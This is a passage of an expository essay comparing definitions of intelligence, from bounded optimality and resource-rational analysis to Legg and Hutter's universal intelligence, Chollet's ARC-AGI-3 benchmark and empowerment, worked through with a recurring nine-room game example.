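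This ends the regress for the agent but leaves the designer with a great deal of work. Russell and Subramanian imagined a chess computer with eight megabytes of memory. It could hold any one of about 2 to the power of 67 million programs, and at least one of these must have the best expected results against a given set of grandmasters. They did not know which one, but they did identify the best programs for much simpler machines, such as a mail sorter that has to route each letter before the next arrives.

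One of their examples has three decision procedures, which take two, five and seven seconds and produce decisions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the deadline is at eight seconds, the machine should run the seven-second procedure, and if it is at six, the five-second one. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first ten seconds, the seven-second procedure on its own finishes in time in three cases out of ten, so it is worth 0.21 on average. The five-second procedure finishes in time in half the cases and is worth 0.25.

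Russell and Subramanian suggested that artificial intelligence might be usefully described as the study of bounded optimality, though they added that this claim might not stand the test of time. Like those who define intelligence by its effects, they judged an agent first by what it does, not by whether it thinks. But their definition rules out Block's look-up table on any machine that could be built, which a purely outward definition cannot do. The table would not fit in such a machine's memory, so it is not among the programs from which the best is chosen. On an imaginary machine with enough memory, the table might well be the best program.

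### The price of information

Bounded optimality specifies which program is best, but not how a limited agent will behave. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun gave a general account of that behaviour in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (2012). They start from a default distribution, p₀, which gives the probability of each choice if the agent does no thinking. Thinking moves the agent from p₀ to a new distribution, p, and takes more information processing the further p is from p₀.

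Ortega and Braun derived the form of this cost from a few assumptions. A less probable result must cost more to reach, and the total must not depend on how the agent divides up the work. For example, narrowing nine rooms down to one should cost the same whether the agent does it in a single step or first narrows them down to three. Only a logarithm satisfies both conditions. The agent therefore chooses p to maximise

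Σ p(x) U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) log [p(x)/p₀(x)]

The first sum is expected utility. The second is the information needed to depart from the default, and 1/β is its price, so a high β means that thinking is cheap. The solution is

p(x) = p₀(x) exp(βU(x)) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each choice becomes more likely than it was by default if its utility is high, and β determines by how much.

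If the default in the original nine-room game is to pick a room at random, and the room with the prize is worth 1 and the others 0, then the probability of choosing the prize is e^β/(e^β + 8).

| β | Probability of the prize | Information used, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 2.73 |
| No limit | 1 | 3.17 |

An agent with β = 0 can't do any thinking and picks at random. One with unlimited β always gets the prize, using the 3.17 bits needed to single out one room in nine. The result also depends on the agent's default behaviour. If it would otherwise pick a door at random at each choice, it already gets the prize half the time, and β = 2 raises the probability to 0.88.

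Ortega and Braun argued that such an agent need not reason about its limits, so allowing for costs as well as maximising utility does not have to make its problem harder than economic man's. It can sample options at random, keep the best and stop when its resources run out. In this account the agent satisfices, but an observer who watches many such searches will find a pattern of choices like the one in the formula and describe it as optimisation. In the nine-room game, an agent that draws rooms at random, and may draw the same one twice, has found the prize with probability 0.51 after six draws and 0.95 after 25.

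### Do people use their minds well?

Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths applied bounded optimality to human beings in *Resource-rational analysis* (2020). They ask which heuristic, or mental shortcut, gives the highest expected utility after subtracting the utility lost to the time and mental effort it takes. People need not work this out, because evolution, learning and childhood development have usually given them a fairly good heuristic already. A psychologist who knows the task and the mind's limits can calculate the best heuristic and compare it with what people do.

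One such study found that people's planning achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time spent, although their steps matched the best strategy only about 55% of the time. This is possible because a different step is often nearly as good. In the hall, a player with an aspiration level of 0.5 often stops when the best rule would go on, but still nets about 95% as much.

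In another study, people chose between bets whose payoffs depended on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. Each payoff was hidden until the person clicked on it. The researchers used a computer method to find the best strategy for cases where the stakes were low and one colour was much more likely than the rest. The strategy was to check only the payoffs for that colour and take the first bet that paid enough. Psychologists had not described this strategy before, and a follow-up experiment found that people used it for exactly the kind of problem where it was best. Predicting new behaviour in this way is better evidence than fitting an explanation to behaviour already known.

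The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer took Simon's ideas in a different direction with his theory of *ecological rationality*, which holds that people rely on simple heuristics suited to the structure of particular natural environments. With the take-the-best heuristic, for example, a person guessing which of two cities is larger checks one clue at a time, starting with the most reliable, and decides by the first clue that distinguishes them. Such rules sometimes do better than methods that use much more information. Gigerenzer therefore compares heuristics with one another in real conditions and sees little use in an ideal optimum, which nobody can compute in most natural situations.

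The hall shows why this matters. The figure of 0.68 is right only if the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they only go up to 0.6 and the player doesn't know it, a player with the "optimal" rule looks into all eight rooms without finding a reward high enough to stop, and nets 0.13. A player who looks into three rooms and takes the best nets 0.30. The three-room rule nets 0.60 in the hall as first described, so it does 0.08 worse than the "optimal" rule in that case but 0.17 better when rewards only go up to 0.6.

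Lieder and Griffiths accept much of this. In a second version of their formula, a heuristic has to be the best given what the person has been able to learn about the environment, rather than the best for the actual environment. They expect people to fall short even of that, because evolution and learning have limits too. The remaining disagreement is mostly about method. Lieder and Griffiths derive a heuristic from a calculated optimum and then test it, while Gigerenzer looks for heuristics that people use and asks where they work.

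### Can a limit excuse anything?

If limits can make a choice rational, a theorist might defend any behaviour by inventing the right limit. This objection is correct when there is only one observation to explain. In the hall, an aspiration level of z is best if each look lowers the payoff by (1 − z)²/2. A player who stops at 0.5 is choosing perfectly if each look really lowers it by 0.125, perhaps because looking is tiring, and one who always takes the first room is choosing perfectly if each look lowers it by 0.5. Since every aspiration level is best for some such reduction, the level alone can never show that the player chose badly.

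The theory becomes testable once the theorist has to keep the same cost in a new situation. Suppose all the rewards double for the player who stops at 0.5. If each look costs this player 0.125, the best rule is now to hold out for about 1.29, so a player who only doubles the old threshold to 1 does not fit the explanation. No cost of looking can explain a player who sees a room worth 0.9, keeps looking and then enters one worth 0.4. A theorist could still add that the player had forgotten the better room, and could keep adding such limits indefinitely.

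The evidence from people is more mixed. In one common experiment, people watch a cloud of moving dots and judge whether more of them are going left or right. Researchers can calculate how confident people should be before deciding if they want to earn the most per minute, but people wait too long, gathering more evidence than they need. The theory also predicts that people will think harder as the stakes rise, and experiments support this. People choosing between two uncertain rewards pick the better one more consistently when more money is at stake.

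When predictions fail, Lieder and Griffiths tell researchers to revise their assumptions about the task or the mind's limits and try again. These revisions need not become excuses, because researchers may also stop while people still fall well short of the predictions, provided they have made a reasonable attempt to model the limits from the available evidence. That condition matters most, because a limit tells us nothing new unless the evidence for it comes from somewhere other than the behaviour it is supposed to explain, such as another experiment. The same applies to Ortega and Braun's β and even more to their default, since a theorist who can choose any default after seeing people's choices can reproduce any pattern of choices.

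### Intelligence as coping without enough

Most of these authors were studying rationality, but Wang used the idea of limits to define intelligence itself. He defines it as an information processor's ability to adapt to its surroundings "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". By "insufficient" he means that the system has a fixed capacity, that new tasks may arrive at any moment and must be dealt with in time, and that those tasks can be about anything. The system can't rely on ready-made procedures, because it will meet problems for which it has none, or none that it has the resources to run.

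On this definition, the opposite of intelligence is a fixed ability, however great. Wang calls such an ability instinct in animals and computation in computers. Block's machine is an extreme case, since its tape holds an answer to everything and it never has to cope with anything new. The definition also excludes the thermostat, and even the player in the original nine-room game, who knows the plan and where the prize is and so has nothing to adapt to. A player in the hall would need intelligence if nobody had said how the rewards were distributed and the player had to adjust the aspiration level after each look.

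Wang accepts that instinct is usually simpler and more efficient than intelligence in a stable environment, and that neither works in a completely unpredictable one. He also insists that adaptation refers to "the attempt, not the consequence", so a system that adjusts sensibly to its past experience is adapting even if the future turns out differently and the adjustment makes things worse. This is very different from defining intelligence as control over the future, because a system could be intelligent and achieve very little.

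*Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a published reply to Wang, recommends giving success at tasks a slightly larger role in his definition, which would bring it closer to how we speak of clever animals and human experts. Wang's wording in *A General Theory of Intelligence* is already closer to this. He describes intelligence there as the ability of a system "to achieve its goals with insufficient knowledge and resources". A system that always tried but never achieved anything would satisfy the earlier definition but not this one.

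### What counts as means

Wang, Russell and Subramanian, and the resource-rational psychologists all judge a system by how well it chooses with the means it has, rather than by the size of the result. Suppose one player in the hall looks into all eight rooms and leaves with 0.95, while another finds 0.70 at the first look and stops. The first player gets the larger reward, but the second chose better and is also ahead, by 0.65 to 0.55, after the deduction for looking. The same approach explains Chen's case of the ordinary person inside a superhuman robot, because the person has greater means but uses them no better than before.

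But if we judge a system only relative to its means, a thermostat could score higher than a person. It may be running the best program that its switch allows, which would make it perfectly bounded-optimal, while people achieve 86% in the planning study. Hardly anyone would conclude that the thermostat is more intelligent. To avoid that conclusion, we have to count some resources as part of the system and others as its means. Memory and speed of thought seem to be part of the person, unlike money and muscles. Simon had already noticed that this line is uncertain when he wrote that part of what we call the environment may lie "within the skin of the biological organism".

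Energy at least offers a measure of means that applies to brains and computers alike. Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, divides the power a system uses by its score on a set of tasks, with harder tasks weighted more heavily:

Φ = P/I

If two systems both score 0.8, but one uses 400 watts and the other 20, their ratios of power to score are 500 and 25, so the second is 20 times as efficient. Perrier derives a minimum for this ratio from Landauer's principle, which is that erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. The minimum depends on the assumption that a system's score can't exceed a fixed multiple of the number of such irreversible operations it performs. Perrier acknowledges that it is unclear how generally this assumption holds.

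In *Watts-per-Intelligence Part II* (2026), Perrier separates the energy a system uses in operation from the energy it uses for training or adapting. If training takes 1,000 joules and then saves two joules on every task, the system breaks even after 500 tasks. Perrier proves that training or adapting can't save energy overall unless the system gets some minimum amount of use, because a system can only work faster on a class of tasks if it contains information about that class, and storing information takes energy. Apart from a fixed constant, an eightfold reduction in work requires at least three bits of information. Storing a table of answers doesn't count as this kind of adaptation, because the table's advantage disappears as new tasks arrive.

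Watts per unit of intelligence can't define intelligence, because calculating it requires an intelligence score, which, as Djordjevic observes, Perrier takes from behaviour. The ratio also has the same problem with thermostats, since a device that scores 0.001 on a thousandth of a watt has a ratio of 1, far better than either of the systems above. Djordjevic reports capability and efficiency separately. The measures he reviews include Takahashi and Hayashi's empowerment per joule, which divides a system's capacity for control by the energy it uses. His own measure of efficiency is the useful structure a system gains for each joule it dissipates while learning. A trained system that has stopped learning scores zero on this measure, even if it is highly capable.

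## Achieving goals in many environments: Legg and Hutter's definition of 2007 and its revisions

Whereas Simon asked what a limited chooser can manage, Marcus Hutter described an agent without limits. He introduced this agent, AIXI, in 2000, and assumed only that its environment follows some rule that a computer could calculate, possibly with an element of chance. At each step AIXI considers every rule that fits what it has observed, gives simpler rules more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward from then on. No computer program can carry out this procedure exactly.

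Hutter also ranked agents by intelligence, with AIXI at the top, and Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) turned that ranking into a numerical measure. Hutter had constructed the ranking to reflect the equations for AIXI, so AIXI's top score is not independent evidence for the measure. Legg and Hutter looked for other support in what experts had already said about intelligence.

### What seventy definitions have in common

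*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists 18 definitions from dictionaries and other collective sources, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Legg and Hutter found three recurring features. Intelligence belongs to an agent that interacts with an environment, it relates to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They summarise these features as "intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...".

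Some of the definitions are very close to this. The psychologist Robert Sternberg defined intelligence as your skill in achieving whatever you want in life, which is almost a definition of steering. Others, such as Lewis Terman's "ability to carry on abstract thinking", don't mention success. Legg and Hutter reply that reasoning, planning and abstract thought all help an agent to achieve its goals, so their summary covers these abilities without listing them. A list might also omit abilities that machines have and people lack.

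That is a good reason not to list abilities, but the summary is closer to AI researchers' usage than to anyone else's. The word "goal" occurs in nine of the 18 definitions by AI researchers, including Legg and Hutter's own, but in only two of the 35 by psychologists and none of the 18 from collective sources. Many of the others refer to adapting or solving problems, which also implies that something counts as success, but they don't specify what.

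### The formula

An agent may not understand language, so nobody can simply tell it what to aim for. Legg and Hutter solve this as animal trainers do, with rewards. On each turn the agent receives an observation and a reward, then acts. Its universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), added up over all environments μ in E

The agent's policy, π, can depend on everything that has happened so far. The agent can be an algorithm or a person pressing buttons. An environment, μ, gives the probability of each possible observation and reward, given the history up to that point. The set E contains every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.

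V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1. Because the total is limited, Legg and Hutter don't have to decide how much an early reward should count compared with a late one. That depends on how rewards are distributed over time in each environment.

K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while an irregular string of the same length usually needs a program about as long as the string itself. The length also depends on the programming language, which is defined by an idealised computer called the *reference machine*.

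The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit of K(μ). Some such weighting is needed because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally in a finite total. Legg and Hutter chose this one to express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. For example, people taking an IQ test are expected to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

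The weighting also helps with Chen's complaint that results cannot distinguish foresight from luck. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who points to twenty $10 notes one at a time and asks "Yes or no?" The player gets the note for saying yes and loses it for saying no. By the thirteenth note any sensible player says yes, but this questioner shoots anyone who says yes to that one. A player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. A game with such a twist generally takes a longer program to describe than the same game without it, so the version with the twist has less weight, and the sensible player scores higher overall.

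Adding up scores over many environments also separates general ability from narrow skill. The chess computer Deep Blue would score well at chess and badly almost everywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple program that records which actions brought rewards and usually repeats the best one. A program that remembers two steps instead of one ranks higher, and one that also plans two steps ahead ranks above that. Legg and Hutter thought people might not score far above some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain specialises in handling signals from human senses.

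### Two buildings and two languages

A variant of the nine-room game shows how the weights work. In building A, the prize is behind the left door. In building B, it is in the fifth room off the hall. The player plays ten rounds in one of the buildings without knowing which, and receives 0.1 each time it finds the prize. Suppose that in one programming language the shortest description of A takes 3 bits and the shortest description of B takes 10. Real descriptions would be much longer, but the ratio between the weights depends only on the seven-bit difference.

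A player that always goes left earns 1 in building A and nothing in building B. Its score over these two environments alone is 2⁻³, or 0.125. A player that always enters the fifth room scores 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001. In another language with a short command for the fifth room, the two lengths might be reversed. The scores would then swap, even though the players and buildings had not changed.

| Player | Score if A takes 3 bits and B takes 10 | Score if A takes 10 bits and B takes 3 |
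|---|---|---|
| Always goes left | 0.125 | 0.001 |
| Always enters the fifth room | 0.001 | 0.125 |
| Tries left, then each room in turn, and stays with the prize | 0.125 | 0.063 |

The player in the last row can learn. It finds the prize immediately in building A and in the sixth round in building B, where it therefore earns 0.5. Changing the language halves its score, while the score of the player that always goes left falls by a factor of 128. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that a new reference machine can change how agents rank, but thought the effect would be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple.

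Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how bad the effect can be when nothing restricts the choice of reference machine. They constructed an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows some fixed policy, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. A suitable reference machine gives this environment a very short description and therefore a large weight. If AIXI uses that machine, it will follow the policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. Because it never departs from the policy, it never finds out whether doing so would end its rewards. In a game of predicting ones and zeros, AIXI could keep following a policy that gets a third of them right, even though tossing a coin would get half right.

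AIXI with one reference machine can therefore score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a measure that uses another. Any computable policy, even doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum under some reference machine. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

The choice of machine affects Kolmogorov complexity itself much less, because changing the machine alters the length of every description by at most a fixed number of bits. In pure prediction, this adds at most a fixed number of mistakes. An agent that acts is worse off, because its first mistake may be irreversible or may keep it from the evidence that would correct it.

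One reply is that the machines in these proofs are unnatural and we should use a natural one. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory test of naturalness. Markus Müller tried to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another, and proved that the calculation has no stable answer. Another proposal is to allow only machines that can simulate, and be simulated by, some standard machine with a short extra program. This moves the problem to the choice of the standard machine, and it may not exclude the bad machines. A bad machine needs only seven extra bits to simulate the standard one, even if it makes AIXI keep to the fixed policy until AIXI expects less than 1% of the maximum reward. The program for simulating the bad machine on the standard one can also be fairly short if the policy is as simple as doing nothing.

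*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) mentions a more modest remedy, which is to choose a "symmetric" weighting that gives an agent acting at random a score of 1/2. That fixes one point on the scale but not the order of the other agents, which matters most. Changing the reference machine can change which of two agents counts as more intelligent, whereas changing from Celsius to Fahrenheit never changes which of two rooms is warmer. Someone who adopts Carnap's approach can still pick a simple machine and use it consistently. The measure would be exact and perhaps useful, but it would partly reflect a convention.

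### Unlimited computation and free experience

Even after choosing a machine, nobody could compute the measure. No program can find the shortest description of every environment, so nobody can work out all the weights. Legg and Hutter answer that a definition need not be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any significant regularity, although nobody can check for every possible regularity. If they defined randomness by a fixed list of checks, somebody could construct a regular sequence that passed them all.

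For practical tests, Legg and Hutter suggest complexity measures that also account for a program's running time, which makes the measures computable. José Hernández-Orallo had already used one in the C-Test, which asks people to continue sequences of letters. For example, the sequence a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9 and continues with m. People's results looked reasonable, but continuing a sequence does not require them to act on an environment and learn from what happens.

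Another objection is that the formula ignores how much computation an agent uses. An agent that thinks for a century between moves scores the same as one that makes those moves immediately. Several definitions in the survey mention limited resources, including Wang's and one by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Legg and Hutter call such conditions "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if limits are a fact of nature, every real agent already has them. If somebody discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that machines built with it were intelligent. And if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

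The rat is a good argument against dividing intelligence by brain size, but a less persuasive one against including any limit at all, as the look-up table shows. Leike and Hutter prove that a computer can get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by storing AIXI's moves for a long enough opening period in a table. Block's look-up table machine would therefore be near the top of the scale. Legg and Hutter accept this, and write that they "simply do not care" whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. Anyone who does care could use bounded optimality, which compares only programs that a given machine can run.

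The formula also ignores what agents knew before the test, although it favours those that learn quickly during it, since they start collecting rewards sooner. The player that always goes left scores 0.125 in the first language without learning anything, because its designer supplied the answer.

### Chollet's price on experience

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet based a different definition on this. He argued that skill at a task is a poor guide to intelligence, because developers can raise a system's skill as much as they like with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. He instead defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

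His definition has four main terms. The *scope* is the range of tasks considered. *Priors* are what the system knows before learning, and *experience* is what it takes in while learning. *Generalisation difficulty* is how far the situations it must handle go beyond those it has already met. Roughly, a system is more intelligent if it overcomes more generalisation difficulty with the same amount of priors and experience.

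Suppose three players each visit many buildings, and the prize is always in the room whose door is the same colour as the front gate. One player works this out after three buildings and another after thirty. Once both know the rule they do equally well, but by Chollet's definition the first is much more intelligent. The third player finds the prize every time only because its designer told it the rule, so by the same definition its success shows no intelligence.

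*On a measure of intelligence*, a 2024 dialogue about Chollet's proposal, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it accounts for all of "the sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence". Comparing a child with a judge supports this doubt. The child may learn a language with less effort, but we also call the judge intelligent for what she can do with forty years of experience. Legg and Hutter had noticed that some definitions of intelligence concern what an agent can do now, and others how quickly it could learn to do more.

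### ARC-AGI-3

Chollet published his definition with a set of puzzles now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns one grid of a pair into the other. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) replaced the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to work out both by exploring and then reach the goal.

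If a fairly good human newcomer takes h actions to finish a level and the model takes a, the model scores (h/a)² for that level, with a cap for models that take fewer actions than the human. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human therefore scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more than early ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation considered only games that at least two of them finished. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), this scoring should allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI systems use their actions.

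When the test appeared in March 2026, the best leading model scored 0.5%. The Foundation stopped each attempt at five times the usual human number of actions, so a completed level scored at least about 4%. The models must therefore have failed nearly every level. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79% on the standard set-up, according to the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). A model that finished every level equally efficiently would get that score by taking about an eighth more actions than the human baseline. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Adapted set-ups can raise scores without making a model better at new games in general. In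 the Foundation's early tests, one raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

A model can score 70% or more on the standard set-up only if it finishes most levels in not many more moves than people need. These scores measure only part of what Chollet's definition covers, because the formula counts the model's actions in the game but not what it learned in training. That omission can matter a great deal. When the ARC Prize Foundation checked Google's Gemini 3 on earlier puzzles, the model's reasoning used the test's own colour code, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta, although the prompt had not mentioned it. The Foundation concluded that the model had probably been trained on a lot of ARC data. It therefore keeps 110 of the 135 ARC-AGI-3 games private and deliberately makes them unlike the public ones.

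The test does not penalise computation either. A model can reason for any length of time between moves, because only moves that affect the game count as actions. ARC-AGI-3 thus penalises the use of experience during the test, which Legg and Hutter's formula does only indirectly, but like the formula it does not penalise thinking.

### Whose goal?

Legg and Hutter's definition is close to defining intelligence as control. An environment that gives a reward of 0.7 whatever the agent does adds the same amount to every agent's score, so any difference between two scores must come from environments in which actions affect rewards. All agents also face the same environments with the same available actions, so none gains an advantage from a strong body or a large fortune. The measure therefore avoids the objection that powerful people would count as the most intelligent.

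But an agent only needs to affect its reward. Many of the environments in the sum are pure prediction tasks, in which the agent guesses the next symbol and the sequence continues the same way whatever it guesses. A perfect weather forecaster would earn the maximum reward in such an environment without changing the weather. Most people would call the forecaster intelligent, which counts in favour of Legg and Hutter's definition and against definitions that require control over outcomes in the wider world.

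The goal also comes from outside the agent, because the environment determines when rewards arrive. Legg and Hutter chose this arrangement because an agent in complete control of its own rewards could give itself the maximum all the time, which they compared to a person taking drugs. They granted that a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system to interpret the state of the world and reward the agent accordingly. The goal system would still determine what counts as success.

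Suppose a player in building A or B wants to be in the third room off the hall, and goes there in all ten rounds. Its record is perfect by the standard of steering, but its universal intelligence in those two buildings is zero because the prize is somewhere else. The designers also choose the goal in ARC-AGI-3, even though the Foundation lists "goal-setting" among the abilities it tests. The player has to discover that goal without help, and would score nothing for inventing a better game on the same grid and playing it brilliantly. Sternberg's definition allows for different aims, such as good grades or a career in basketball, and would judge each person by their own.

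## Empowerment: control measured as information, from 2005

Sternberg, Legg and Hutter all assume that an agent has a goal, but an agent sometimes has to act without a particular one. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), the computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed that such an agent should seek states in which its actions make the most difference to what it later senses. They called the size of this difference *empowerment* and summed up their advice as "everything else being equal, keep your options open".

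Klyubin and colleagues were looking for a drive that evolution might have given to every kind of animal. Selection works largely through deaths, and a population can try only a few of the possible behaviours, so an animal would benefit from an inner sign of which situations are better. *Empowerment*, their second paper that year, mentions the sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's status in its group and the money in a person's bank account. Each of these suits only one kind of creature, but in every case having more of it lets the creature do more. Players of the board game Othello use a similar quantity called mobility, the number of moves open to a player.

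However, counting an agent's possible actions is not enough to measure its control. An agent with a hundred possible actions has no control if they all have the same result, and little control if the same action has a different result each time. A measure of control has to account for both whether different actions have different results and how predictable those results are.

### Variety minus noise

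Klyubin and colleagues used the mutual information between what an agent does and what it senses afterwards:

E = max I(A; S), over all probability distributions p(a)

A is an action or a sequence of actions, and S is what the agent's sensors register at the end. Engineers call this maximum the *channel capacity*. For a telephone line, it is the most information the line can carry. Here the environment takes the place of the line, and the agent both sends and receives.

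This quantity splits into two entropies:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S|A)

H(S) is the variety of the outcomes. H(S|A) is the uncertainty that remains once the agent's action is known, which is due to noise. If every action has a fixed result, H(S|A) is zero, and H(S) is greatest when all the outcomes are equally likely. Empowerment is then the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can reach, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in their introduction to the subject, also called *Empowerment*.

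In the nine-room game, the hall leads to eight rooms, so its empowerment is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. The sealed prize room has no empowerment, because none of the player's actions there change anything. At the start, empowerment depends on how far ahead one looks.

| State | Empowerment over one step | Empowerment over two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 bit (hall or prize room) | 3.17 bits (nine rooms) |
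| Hall | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Prize room | 0 bits | 0 bits |

An agent that maximises empowerment compares the two states it can enter next. The state on the right has 3 bits of empowerment and the one on the left has none, so the agent goes right.

Suppose the hall is round and its floor is slippery, so a player who aims for one door slides through the next one half the time. If the player picks doors at random, the outcomes still have 3 bits of variety. But knowing which door the player aimed for leaves two equally likely rooms, which is one bit of noise. Subtracting that bit lowers empowerment to 2 bits. The player can obtain those 2 bits by using only every other door, because the four resulting pairs of rooms never overlap. Subtracting noise also distinguishes empowerment from the causal path entropy that Wissner-Gross later used, which counts possible futures whether or not the agent's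 actions select among them.

Taking the maximum matters because an agent's usual behaviour can understate how much choice it has. The player who chooses doors at random produces only 2.5 bits of variety. To reach 3.17 bits, the player would have to go left one time in nine. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012) give a more extreme case in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, where 99 of an agent's 100 actions lead to one state and the last leads to another. Choosing among the actions with equal probability gives about 0.08 bits, which suggests that the agent has almost no choice. Its empowerment is 1 bit, because it can bring about either state. The distribution that achieves the maximum is used only to measure the agent's options, so an agent that seeks empowerment need not act at random.

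### What the agent can sense

In an early experiment, Klyubin and colleagues placed a simulated agent on an endless grid, where it could move to any of the four neighbouring cells or stay put. In five steps it can reach 61 cells, so its empowerment is 5.93 bits wherever it stands. A fixed box blocks some moves and lowers empowerment nearby, to as low as 5.86 bits. A box that the agent can push raises it, to as high as 7.79 bits, because the agent can finish in the same cell with the box in different places. If the agent can push the box but cannot see it, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere.

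The agent that can't see the box changes the world just as much as the agent that can. Because empowerment counts only changes the agent can sense, it leaves out much of what most people would call control over the future. A factory owner whose waste kills the fish in a distant lake gets no empowerment from it if the owner never finds out. This restriction makes sense for a drive, since an animal can't act on differences it will never detect, but it is harder to justify in a definition of control.

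An empowerment-seeking agent doesn't have to be given a goal, but someone has to decide which differences its sensor detects, and that choice acts something like a goal. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) treats the sensor as selecting which parts of the future state the agent seeks to control. In the nine-room game, suppose the player's only sensor is a light that comes on when the player has the prize. The light stays off in all eight rooms beyond the hall, so the hall's empowerment drops from 3 bits to zero, the same as the sealed room's, and the player no longer has any reason to go right.

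### How far ahead to look

The number of steps, or *horizon*, can change what the agent does. Suppose the player may also stand still, at the start or in the hall, but can't go back. In one step, the player can reach three outcomes from the start (1.58 bits) and nine from the hall (3.17 bits), so it goes to the hall. In two steps, it can reach eleven from the start (3.46 bits) and still nine from the hall, so it stays at the start. In either case it then waits forever, because entering a room would reduce its empowerment to zero.

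Klyubin and colleagues found a similar effect in a maze of 100 cells. With a horizon of one step, only the walls next to the agent affect its empowerment. With ten steps, empowerment is generally highest in cells with a short average distance to the rest of the maze. With a long enough horizon, the agent can reach every cell from every other, so all cells have the same empowerment, log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after beings so powerful that no situation is more useful to them than any other.

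A longer horizon also takes more computation. With five actions to choose from at each step, there are 3,125 sequences of five steps and nearly ten million of ten. For simplicity, most calculations assume that the agent fixes the whole sequence in advance. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) instead lets later actions depend on what the agent has sensed so far, so that an agent on a slippery floor can correct a slip.

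There is no general rule for choosing the horizon. Jung and colleagues used the shortest one that produced the behaviour they wanted. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) note in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* that short and long horizons generally lead to different actions. If researchers choose the horizon by looking at the resulting behaviour, the measure partly reflects their own idea of good behaviour.

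### A pendulum, a bicycle and a gymnast

Jung and colleagues tested whether an agent that seeks only empowerment would do anything useful. In one simulation, the agent controlled a pendulum whose motor was too weak to lift it straight up, so it had to swing the pendulum back and forth to build up enough energy. At each moment the agent worked out where each possible push would lead and chose the one leading to the state with the highest empowerment over three steps. It swung the pendulum up and kept it balanced in nearly the same way as a controller designed for that purpose.

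Nobody had told the agent to get the pendulum upright. It seeks that position because a small push there decides which way the pendulum falls, so different pushes soon lead to very different states. At the bottom, gravity pulls the pendulum back whatever the weak motor does.

The same method kept a simulated bicycle upright for 20 seconds from many starting positions, since a fallen bicycle has zero empowerment. It also swung a two-part robot, like a gymnast on a high bar, into a handstand and balanced it there, though the researchers had included a ready-made balancing routine among the robot's actions. They had to add random noise to all three simulations, because without it every push leads to a slightly different state and empowerment is at its maximum everywhere. They set both the amount of noise and the horizon by trial and error.

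In a second experiment, the empowerment agent had to learn how the pendulum responds to the motor. It got the pendulum near upright after about 250 transitions (moves from one state to the next). RMAX, a standard learning program that the researchers penalised for every moment away from upright, needed more than ten times as many. The empowerment agent settled into steady behaviour after three attempts of 500 steps each, while RMAX took 23 to 165 attempts, depending on how finely it divided up the states. Once it had learned, RMAX did the task somewhat better than the empowerment agent.

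The tenfold difference is partly due to the empowerment agent's better learning method, which generalises from each state to similar ones. RMAX divided the states into a grid and had to visit every cell. Jung and colleagues could not simply give RMAX the better method, because the penalty was the same everywhere except in a tiny region at the top, and the method would soon have predicted the same penalty there too. But the experiment does show one advantage of empowerment, since an agent seeking it needs to learn only how the world works and not also where the rewards are.

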